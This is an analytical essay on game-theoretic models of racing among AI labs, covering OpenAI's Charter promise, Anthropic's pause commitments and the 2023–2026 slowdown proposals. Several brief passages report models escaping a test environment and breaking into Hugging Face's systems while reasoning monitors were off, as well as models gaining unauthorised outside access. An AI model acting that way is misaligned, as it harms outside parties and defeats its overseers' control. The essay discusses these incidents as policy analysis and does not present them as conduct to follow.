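# Prisoner's dilemma reasoning in competition between AI labs

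## The prisoner's dilemma and the argument that someone else will build it

A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other. Social scientists have long used the game to explain arms races and price wars, and people who work on artificial intelligence now apply it to themselves. In their version, the players are frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Defecting means racing to build more capable models as fast as possible, while cooperating means slowing down and using the time to make the models safe. In July 2026, lab employees petitioned Washington for help in slowing the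 field. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described their position as one in which everyone might be safer if all the labs slowed together, but a lab that slows alone risks defeat.

A simpler idea underlies this reasoning, the replacement argument that if we don't build it, someone else will. On this view, holding back changes only who builds the technology. Sam Altman made the argument in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015, about six months before they and others founded OpenAI. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The Tom's Hardware article *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* quoted the email after it came out in the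 court case between the two men.

The email makes two claims, and they need different evidence. The first is that another lab will replace any lab that holds back. This is partly a matter of degree, since a replacement that arrives two years later has still given everyone two years. The second is that the replacement would be worse. Altman worried about Google. In Time in 2023, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, reported a newer form of the worry, in which the likely successor is a reckless lab in China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI could simply leave it to authoritarian powers, although the essay called for slowing down. A lab that cares only about profit doesn't need this second claim. It matters to people who would otherwise feel obliged to stop. Every lab can make the claim about the next one,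 but they can't all be the most careful.

### The game in numbers

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If lab B slows, lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better by 1 either way, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Promises don't help by themselves, because a lab that believed its rival's promise to slow would still race.

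The table leaves out the possibility that a disaster at one lab would also harm the other, which most people who worry about advanced AI believe would happen. We can add this by subtracting an expected loss, D, from both labs' payoffs whenever at least one of them races. D is the probability of a disaster multiplied by how bad it would be for the labs.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | −D, 4 − D |
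| **A races** | 4 − D, −D | 1 − D, 1 − D |

Against a racing rival, A still does better by racing, because the loss comes either way and 1 − D is more than −D. Against a rival that slows, A gets 4 − D by racing and 3 by slowing, so it prefers to slow once D is above 1. The game is then a stag hunt, in which each lab does best by matching the other's choice, so A's decision depends on whether it trusts its rival to slow.

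Whether A should slow depends on p, the probability it assigns to B slowing. Slowing is worth 3p − D(1 − p) to A and racing is worth 3p + 1 − D, so slowing is better when p exceeds 1/D. With D = 2, A should slow if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. With D = 10, a chance of just over one in ten is enough.

A second racer might also make matters worse, for instance because two hurried projects have two chances to go wrong. If D is above 1 and the second racer adds a further loss of more than 1 for each lab, slowing is better whatever the rival does, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

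The replacement argument is in effect a claim about that further loss. If someone else will build the same thing anyway, one more lab in the race adds nothing to the danger, and if that rival is reckless, a careful lab that gets there first reduces it. Both claims assume that the rival will race regardless, so they give no reason to race against one that would slow down if it could count on other labs to do the same.

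The remedy depends on which table is right. In a stag hunt, it can be enough for a lab or an outsider to be able to verify that a rival has really slowed, because a lab that sees its rival slow wants to slow too. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a lab races even when it knows its rival has slowed, so stopping it takes a binding rule or a penalty for racing, which would have to be more than 1 in the first table. Repeated play can also keep labs from racing. Suppose each lab slows until the other races, and then races for good. A lab that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round, so it gains nothing by cheating if it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. This works only if labs expect a next round, and a lab that hopes for a decisive lead may not.

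### Which game the labs are playing

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares three games. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons lowers a side's payoff by 1, and the side with more weapons takes 10 from the other, so building is always the better choice. In a "suicide race", any building destroys everyone, so nobody has a reason to build. The third game lies between these, with a 50 percent chance of destruction if anyone builds. Building alone then brings −1 on average, against 0 if both sides refrain. If the other side builds, a player gets −6 by building too and −10 by refraining. Each side therefore wants to do whatever the other does, as in a stag hunt. Calculating with the same payoffs at other odds shows that the arms race becomes a stag hunt at a 45 percent chance of destruction, and that building is never the better choice above 90 percent. Grace says the parameters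 are made up and claims only that nobody should take the arms race for granted.

Another model in the essay is relevant to the idea that a careful lab must win because its replacement would be worse. In this model, the rival puts everything into speed, and full investment in safety cuts the careful lab's chance of winning from 50 percent to zero, but half of the careful lab's safety work also benefits the rival. Unaligned AI (AI whose goals its makers have failed to set as intended) has a 7 percent chance of causing doom. With these numbers, the careful lab should still put everything into safety, because it is better for the rival to win with half of full safety than for the careful lab to have an even chance of winning with no safety. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a racing rival would use the research, which Grace's imagined opponent disputes.

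*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely doom must be for the race to stop being a prisoner's dilemma, which happens when a player whose rival has paused does better by pausing too. The probability must exceed 50 percent if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. If doom is much worse than winning is good, the threshold is therefore below Grace's 45 percent.

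*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about rival economies because its formula has no term for a disaster. Each side's payoff is its own capability minus some multiple of the other's, so a side that pauses only loses ground. The paper justifies this by treating defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and misaligned AI as a prospective one. For a government or company that weighs the two risks this way, D is close to zero and the prisoner's dilemma is the right model.

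D also counts only the labs' own losses, so their choices look much more like a prisoner's dilemma when most of the harm would fall on others. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei feared such a dilemma over the filters that stop models from helping to make biological weapons. For some of Anthropic's models, these filters add close to 5 percent to the cost of serving users. A company that removed them would save that money immediately, while most of the harm from an attack would fall on people with no connection to the company.

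### What makes restraint easier or harder

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would make labs likelier to cooperate, by which they meant keeping up an acceptable level of safety work. All three were then at OpenAI. Let a be a lab's payoff when both cooperate, b its payoff when it cooperates alone, c when it defects alone and d when both defect. With p again for the chance that the other cooperates, a lab should cooperate when

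pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

The inequality implies that labs have more reason to restrain themselves if they trust each other more (a higher p), if they gain more from joint restraint, if a lab that restrains itself alone loses less, if exploiting such a lab brings less, and if a race would be worse for everyone. With the payoffs in the first table, the inequality fails for every value of p, because a lab does better without restraint whether the other lab restrains itself (4 against 3) or not (1 against 0). More trust therefore doesn't help in a strict prisoner's dilemma unless something else changes the payoffs. Askell and colleagues think liability, regulation and customers can do this, and that these are the most likely reason drug companies don't race to the bottom, each cutting safety work to keep up with the others. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage,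 but acknowledge that it may not, since latecomers can copy. The problem is worse when the leaders are closely matched, and in discussing this they cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safer project that is ahead.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modelled closeness and hostility. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e, for enmity, measures how much worse it is for a team if a rival succeeds in its place. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

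If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half and run a 50 percent risk of disaster, although each would do twice as well if both were fully safe. With five teams, the risk is 80 percent. If the enmity between two teams is halved, both choose full safety. Surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know more about capabilities. For two fully hostile teams, it goes from one half to two thirds when each knows its own capability, and it is also two thirds when each knows the other's as well.

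The last result conflicts with the best recent model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In this model, two firms choose a speed at every moment and can see and respond to what the other does, whereas Armstrong's teams choose once. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. The outcome depends on the risk from racing, which the model expresses as a constant rate of disaster.

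| Risk from racing | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

In 2026, "pacing" means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a risk of 0.9, both firms would rather pace together. But against a rival determined to race, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races at once. This is again a stag hunt, though a firm loses very little by wrongly trusting its rival to slow down.

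In the low-risk region, firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even if the rest of the world might prefer that they pace, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma either. When safety starts level with capabilities and two firms would earn more by pacing together, they can keep doing so because each can see the other speed up and respond. If safety is already far behind, the leader keeps racing. Secrecy can bring the dilemma back. When the risk is intermediate and internal models become visible only after a delay, joint pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With a longer delay, a firm can build a lead before its rival notices, so joint pacing fails even though both firms prefer it. For labs that watch each other's releases month by month, this seems a better guide than a model in which each lab chooses once without seeing the other's choice, though Fudenberg and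 Koh model only two firms and real labs have more rivals to watch.

### Labs that disagree about the danger

So far both players have shared one estimate of D. The labs reply that their estimates differ from their rivals'. Amodei, explaining why regulation meets resistance, wrote that many of the companies it would bind "don't believe that autonomy risk is real", meaning the risk that AI systems act on their own against human interests. Suppose that A puts D at 2 and B puts it at 0.5. B expects 3.5 from racing alone and 3 from joint restraint, so B races whatever A does. A knows this and is certain that B will race, so A races too and expects −1 instead of −2. One lab that doubts the danger can therefore start a race that the other considers ruinous. Askell and colleagues anticipated this in 2019, arguing that incautious companies think they have less to lose by defecting, and that cautious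 companies therefore expect them to defect.

Unequal positions can have a similar effect without any disagreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states rather than companies. It finds conditions under which the frontrunner pauses but the laggard keeps racing, because the frontrunner's caution gives the laggard its best chance of catching up.

The heads of the leading Western labs may not disagree as widely as the reply needs them to. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind accept that it is above zero. Such statements are weak evidence of what they believe, and all of them are racing, but racing doesn't prove that they think D is small or that racing serves them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan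 horse race*, compares them to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies can, without knowing what is inside.

If one lab is still sceptical, evidence about the danger could raise its estimate of D. A penalty for racing works without changing anyone's mind, and it need not be large. In the example, if B faced a penalty of slightly more than 0.5 for racing, its best reply to a lab that slows would be to slow too. The two labs would then be in a stag hunt, and verification could assure each that the other was slowing.

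## What OpenAI and Anthropic promised on their own

In 2018 nobody could penalise an AI lab for racing, so OpenAI tried to bind itself. That April it published the Charter, a short statement of principles that includes a promise to stop competing under certain conditions. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, made no such promise and set out to change its rivals' behaviour by example.

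### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI fears that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

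A leader whose closest rival stops competing can spend time on safety without losing first place. The rival may also gain more by joining the leader than by skimping on safety to catch up. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to whoever builds it, the leader has an 80 percent chance of getting there first, and a race brings a 30 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both labs with nothing. If they race, the rival expects 1.4 (20 percent of 70 percent of 10) and the leader expects 5.6. If they join forces and take enough time to avoid the disaster, they have 10 to divide, and both do better than in a race if the rival gets between 14 and 44 percent. Overconfidence can still prevent a deal, because a rival that puts its own chance of winning the race above about 63 percent will want more than the leader is willing to give.

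The promise applies only if the leading lab is careful, so OpenAI remains free to race against a reckless one. This is consistent with the replacement argument, because if the worry is that someone worse will build AGI, there is no reason to race against someone just as good. The promise also gives a leading rival some reason to be careful, since OpenAI would then become its ally.

How much one lab's promise achieves depends on how many others are racing. If only two labs are racing and one joins the other, the race ends. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if one of five fully hostile teams withdraws, the risk of disaster falls only from 80 to 75 percent. OpenAI made its promise when few organisations were openly trying to build AGI.

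The Charter names no one to judge whether a project is value-aligned or close to success, so OpenAI decides. AGI itself has also been hard to define. Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the companies at one point defined AGI by the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they assigned an independent expert panel to verify any announcement of AGI, and in April 2026 they apparently dropped the condition. The Charter's trigger is even harder to apply, because someone has to forecast AGI before it exists.

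Enforcement is also weak. Until 2025, the agreement governing OpenAI's commercial arm put the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI then reorganised that arm as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over the change, points out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the original plan didn't mention the Charter. The attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on including it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the new company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the company would publish the Charter as a description of those principles. A San Francisco court would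 hear any dispute, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. But agreeing to publish the principles may not oblige the company to act on each of them, and Not For Private Gain concluded that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

Another part of the settlement, which could matter more, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. If the choice between racing a safer lab and helping it is a safety issue, the directors couldn't refuse to help on the grounds that shareholders would lose money. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security". The nonprofit that controls the company also has a safety committee, which can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico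 Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked for a delay. But the committee is not very independent of the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from late 2026, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

The promise is also in tension with another part of the Charter, where OpenAI says it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A lab at the cutting edge has more to offer a project it joins. But the closer a rival comes to AGI, the harder OpenAI has to push to keep up, until the point when it is supposed to stop competing. If OpenAI does keep up, no rival gets clearly ahead and the promise never applies.

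### What became of the promise

In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI still named racing that lowers safety standards as a concern of particular importance, and it quoted the promise in a footnote. That November, the board dismissed Altman and approached Anthropic about a merger. Press reports described the approach as part of an attempt to recruit Amodei to succeed Altman, not as a use of the promise. The promise's condition would have been hard to meet anyway, because OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic.

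On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* but did not repeat the Charter's promise. The closest passage says that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That resembles a coordinated pause more than the Charter's promise, since every lab would stay in business. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, but that month OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guided its work. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to explain how it would carry out that promise.

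OpenAI's newer statements contain an argument against ever using it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If two of the strongest labs joined forces, power would be more concentrated and there would be one fewer competitor.

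Some people think OpenAI has already met its own condition. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarises a blog post that argues this because Altman's forecasts pointed to AGI in roughly two years and OpenAI's main models ranked behind those of Anthropic and Google. But leaderboard rank is weak evidence of who will build AGI, and OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that its computing capacity gave it a key advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI did have an incentive to present its position favourably to investors.

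The trigger is also ambiguous. If "success" means building AGI first, three evenly matched labs each have only about a one in three chance, so none would qualify, even if it were certain that one of them would build AGI within two years. If it means building AGI at all, all three might qualify, and OpenAI would have to choose which rival to help. Because of this ambiguity, it is hard to show that OpenAI has broken the promise, and no rival could have relied on it when deciding whether to slow down.

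### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic's plan was to compete at the frontier and pull other companies towards safer practice. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic publishes its safety methods, and other companies can adopt them. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He adds that "Race to the Top" doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

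If this works, it changes the payoffs. If careful work attracts recruits and customers who are worth more to a lab than what it would gain by racing, the lab does better by being careful whatever its rival does, and it needs neither a law nor trust in that rival. This is most plausible for practices that require little sacrifice and that outsiders can see. Slowing down requires much more sacrifice, and a customer who wants the most capable model has no obvious reason to reward it.

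Amodei concedes a tension in the plan, because the leading company has the most influence over the others, but being ahead also speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension but that its record supports the strategy. He says it has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. In 2022, for example, it held back its first Claude chatbot, but OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the chatbot boom by months at most.

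Critics in the AI safety community say that Anthropic's founders sped up AI development before they started the company. Amodei co-led the team at OpenAI that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. He argued for scaling up language models as fast as possible but not releasing them immediately, to leave time to make them safe before less careful developers caught up. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when people in the field considered a few dozen a lot. The critics argue that no other company was ready to do this, so the claim that "someone else will build it" was false for at least a few years, and that people who acted on it helped make it true.

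The length of the delay is a guess, however. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and after GPT-3 its head of research wanted to pool the company's computing power to train one giant model. Google's executives didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. That supports the critics' view that the race wasn't inevitable at the time, but it also means GPT-3 wasn't enough to start it. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI by the time it released ChatGPT, though OpenAI had built it on the line of models they helped create.

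### Did rivals follow?

The best evidence for the race to the top is that other labs published similar policies after Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. That policy requires the company to have stronger safeguards in place as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account, but governments were also asking for such policies, so it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Anthropic. Britain requested them before its AI safety summit in November 2023, and at the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks.

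OpenAI's framework has had some effect. Not For Private Gain reported that the company paused some training and testing in 2026 when its model Astra approached the "critical" level of ability in cyber operations. But the framework contained no safeguards for models at that level, so OpenAI had to improvise them. In May 2026, OpenAI also published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking it, but it leaves out the commitment to stop further development of a model at the critical level. That commitment, which matters most for racing, is therefore still voluntary.

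Recruits can also read a rival's framework more easily than they can find out what happens inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had not been running its monitors, which check the models' written reasoning, on those tests. Anthropic, a lab known for safety, has also had models gain unauthorised access to outside systems.

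### Anthropic rewrites its pause commitment

In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It would do this whatever its rivals did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe with AI. In 2024 it wrote the replacement argument into the policy, saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

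Anthropic went further in February 2026. Under new wording quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the company will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

Whether the old promise was worth keeping depends on which game the labs are playing. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, keeping it could only weaken Anthropic's position. In a stag hunt, the promise could lead rivals to slow down too, as long as they were certain Anthropic would keep it. Anthropic removed most of that certainty when it made the promise depend on its own estimate of its lead.

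The new wording applies when Anthropic has a large lead, which is when restraint is easiest, since a lab that far ahead can slow down and still be first. It doesn't apply when the leaders are level, which is when Askell and colleagues expected the problem to be worse. OpenAI's promise doesn't cover a close race either, because it applies only when a rival is close to AGI and OpenAI is not. If Anthropic were far ahead and OpenAI accepted that Anthropic was value-aligned, the two promises would work well together, because OpenAI would stop competing and Anthropic could use its lead to make the technology safe.

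Anthropic can still do more than its policy requires, as it did when it delayed a training run in November 2026. Amodei wrote that month that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise applies whatever rivals do, but only if Anthropic gives up the belief its whole business rests on.

### The Pentagon dispute

Also in February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Axios observed that if one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in.

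The replacement was very quick, but its effect depends on whether OpenAI agreed to the uses that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns. Critics reply that its agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. If the critics are right, Anthropic's refusal changed the department's supplier but did little to limit the use. If OpenAI held to similar limits, the department still didn't get what it had wanted from Anthropic.

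The episode is weaker evidence about the race to build more capable models. OpenAI already had a model to sell, so it could replace Anthropic as a supplier almost at once. If a lab stops developing new models, rivals may take months or years to fill the gap, which gives everyone else that much more time.

Refusing also did Anthropic less harm than it would have done in the simple game. Anthropic lost a government customer, but within days its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. The race to the top relies on this kind of reward from customers. However, the government penalised Anthropic for its restraint by labelling it a supply chain risk, and other labs could see what might happen to them if they refused.

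Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". He called Anthropic perhaps the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety. He also blamed the companies for the race, saying it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Amodei replies that Anthropic has long advocated mandatory risk assessments. He still defends the race to the top as a powerful way to counteract commercial pressure, but in November 2026 he also proposed legislation that would require outside testing and limit how fast labs can use AI to improve AI.

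## The 2023 pause letter and the 2026 proposals to slow down together

OpenAI and Anthropic each promised restraint on their own terms, whereas the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop together. Published in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, it called on them to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the labs couldn't arrange one quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

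The letter has collected 31,810 signatures. The Future of Life Institute named the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the signatories. Musk also signed, in the same month he incorporated a new AI company, xAI. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei didn't sign. No lab paused in response, and no government imposed a moratorium.

### Why the labs didn't pause in 2023

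Perhaps no lab trusted the others to follow. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said he saw no effective way to pause without involving governments, which is consistent with each lab waiting for the rest. But a lab that worried only about being left behind could have offered to pause if its rivals did, and it would have lost nothing if they refused. No leading lab publicly made that offer in 2023. OpenAI would have given up little by making it, since Altman said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. He objected instead that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed.

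Altman had a point, because the letter required verification without describing any way to do it. It set the limit at systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) referred to "larger" models. Neither word gave labs a number to stay below, because OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it. The letter called on governments to track large pools of computing power, but they would have had to set up that system during the pause. Until then, the labs would have had to take each other's word. Still, a lab that wanted to pause and lacked only verification could have proposed a clearer limit or invited inspectors in.

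Many people at the labs may have thought the danger was too far off for a pause to help. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important for the leading labs to limit how fast they increased computing power. The letter quoted this and said that point was now. Two months later Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that, as TIME reported, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They clearly didn't dismiss the danger, but the statement didn't say when it might arrive or commit them to any action.

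In 2026, Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the labs wouldn't have known what to do with the time. Models couldn't yet act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so Amodei thought that trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

If Amodei is right that a joint pause in 2023 would have achieved nothing, the labs weren't in a prisoner's dilemma then, because pausing together would have left them no better off than racing together. But he is defending his own company's past decision, and his argument is only about research on the models. The letter also called for time to set up regulators, auditors and a way of tracking computing power. These take years to build, and they must be in place before a pause that depends on them can begin.

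### From a conditional offer to a White House accord

By 2026, labs were using AI to do much of the work of building AI. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code being added to the company's codebase. It warned that AI systems might eventually design their own successors, and that humans might then lose control of them. Anthropic also made a kind of offer that no leading lab had made in 2023. It expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and there were reliable ways to verify that they had.

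This covers the close race that Anthropic's February policy left out. If the offer is sincere, it suggests that Anthropic doesn't see itself in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a lab that sees its rival slow does better by racing. If so, Anthropic must think either that a joint slowdown is worth more to it than a lead, or that its rivals would speed up again if it cheated. But Anthropic gave up little by making the offer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* noted that the offer stopped short of a unilateral pledge and depended on systems that didn't exist.

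Favaro and Clark explain why such systems are hard to build. Labs can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and the chips and electricity it needs have many other uses. A lab that secretly carried on while the others paused could take the lead. The labs would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic left these questions open and said it would organise conversations about them.

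On 28 July, lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition to the US government. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

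Leaders at both leading companies supported the petition. Axios reported that OpenAI had helped word it, and Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduced a count in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. xAI was notably missing. In a stag hunt, such signatures help because they show each lab that influential people at its rivals would like to slow down too.

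But the petition won this support partly by leaving out the difficult questions. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that it played down the danger. He compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse and issue a statement about better commutes. thezvi also wanted a stronger opening sentence, but argued that the petition as a whole said about as much as it could without losing important signatories.

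Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slowing down now. His reasons were that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress much faster since about the summer, and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two, if labs spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

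The essay set out three steps. First, every frontier lab would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, ongoing access much like an employee's, so they could check whether the lab was keeping its commitments. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Amodei wrote in November that it had begun working with such evaluators. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

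Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Hassabis also agreed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace in a span of nine hours.

Public agreement is weak evidence of what a lab will do, even in a stag hunt. With D = 2, a lab that plans to race gets 2 if its rival slows and −1 if its rival races too. A lab therefore has a reason to speak in favour of slowing whether it plans to slow or to race. This doesn't show that Altman or Musk was insincere, but a sceptical rival would want to see some action.

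On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the first joint document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

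None of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop AI. A company could double its pace and still comply, as long as its controls kept working. The auditor's reports go to the company's own board, so rivals wouldn't necessarily learn from them whether it had slowed down. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI launched products the same day that would let its AI act more independently.

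| Proposal | What starts a slowdown | How anyone would check | What happens if a lab carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | The letter itself, for systems above GPT-4 | Required, but with no method | Governments impose a moratorium |
| Anthropic's June offer | Other leading labs verifiably slow | Systems still to be built | Anthropic is free to carry on too |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Tools to be developed with US government support | Nothing yet |
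| Amodei's three steps | Labs should slow now, under limits they agree | Evaluators inside each lab | Governments should require evaluators and support limits |
| White House accord | Nothing | An outside auditor, for safety controls only | Nothing, though laws may follow |

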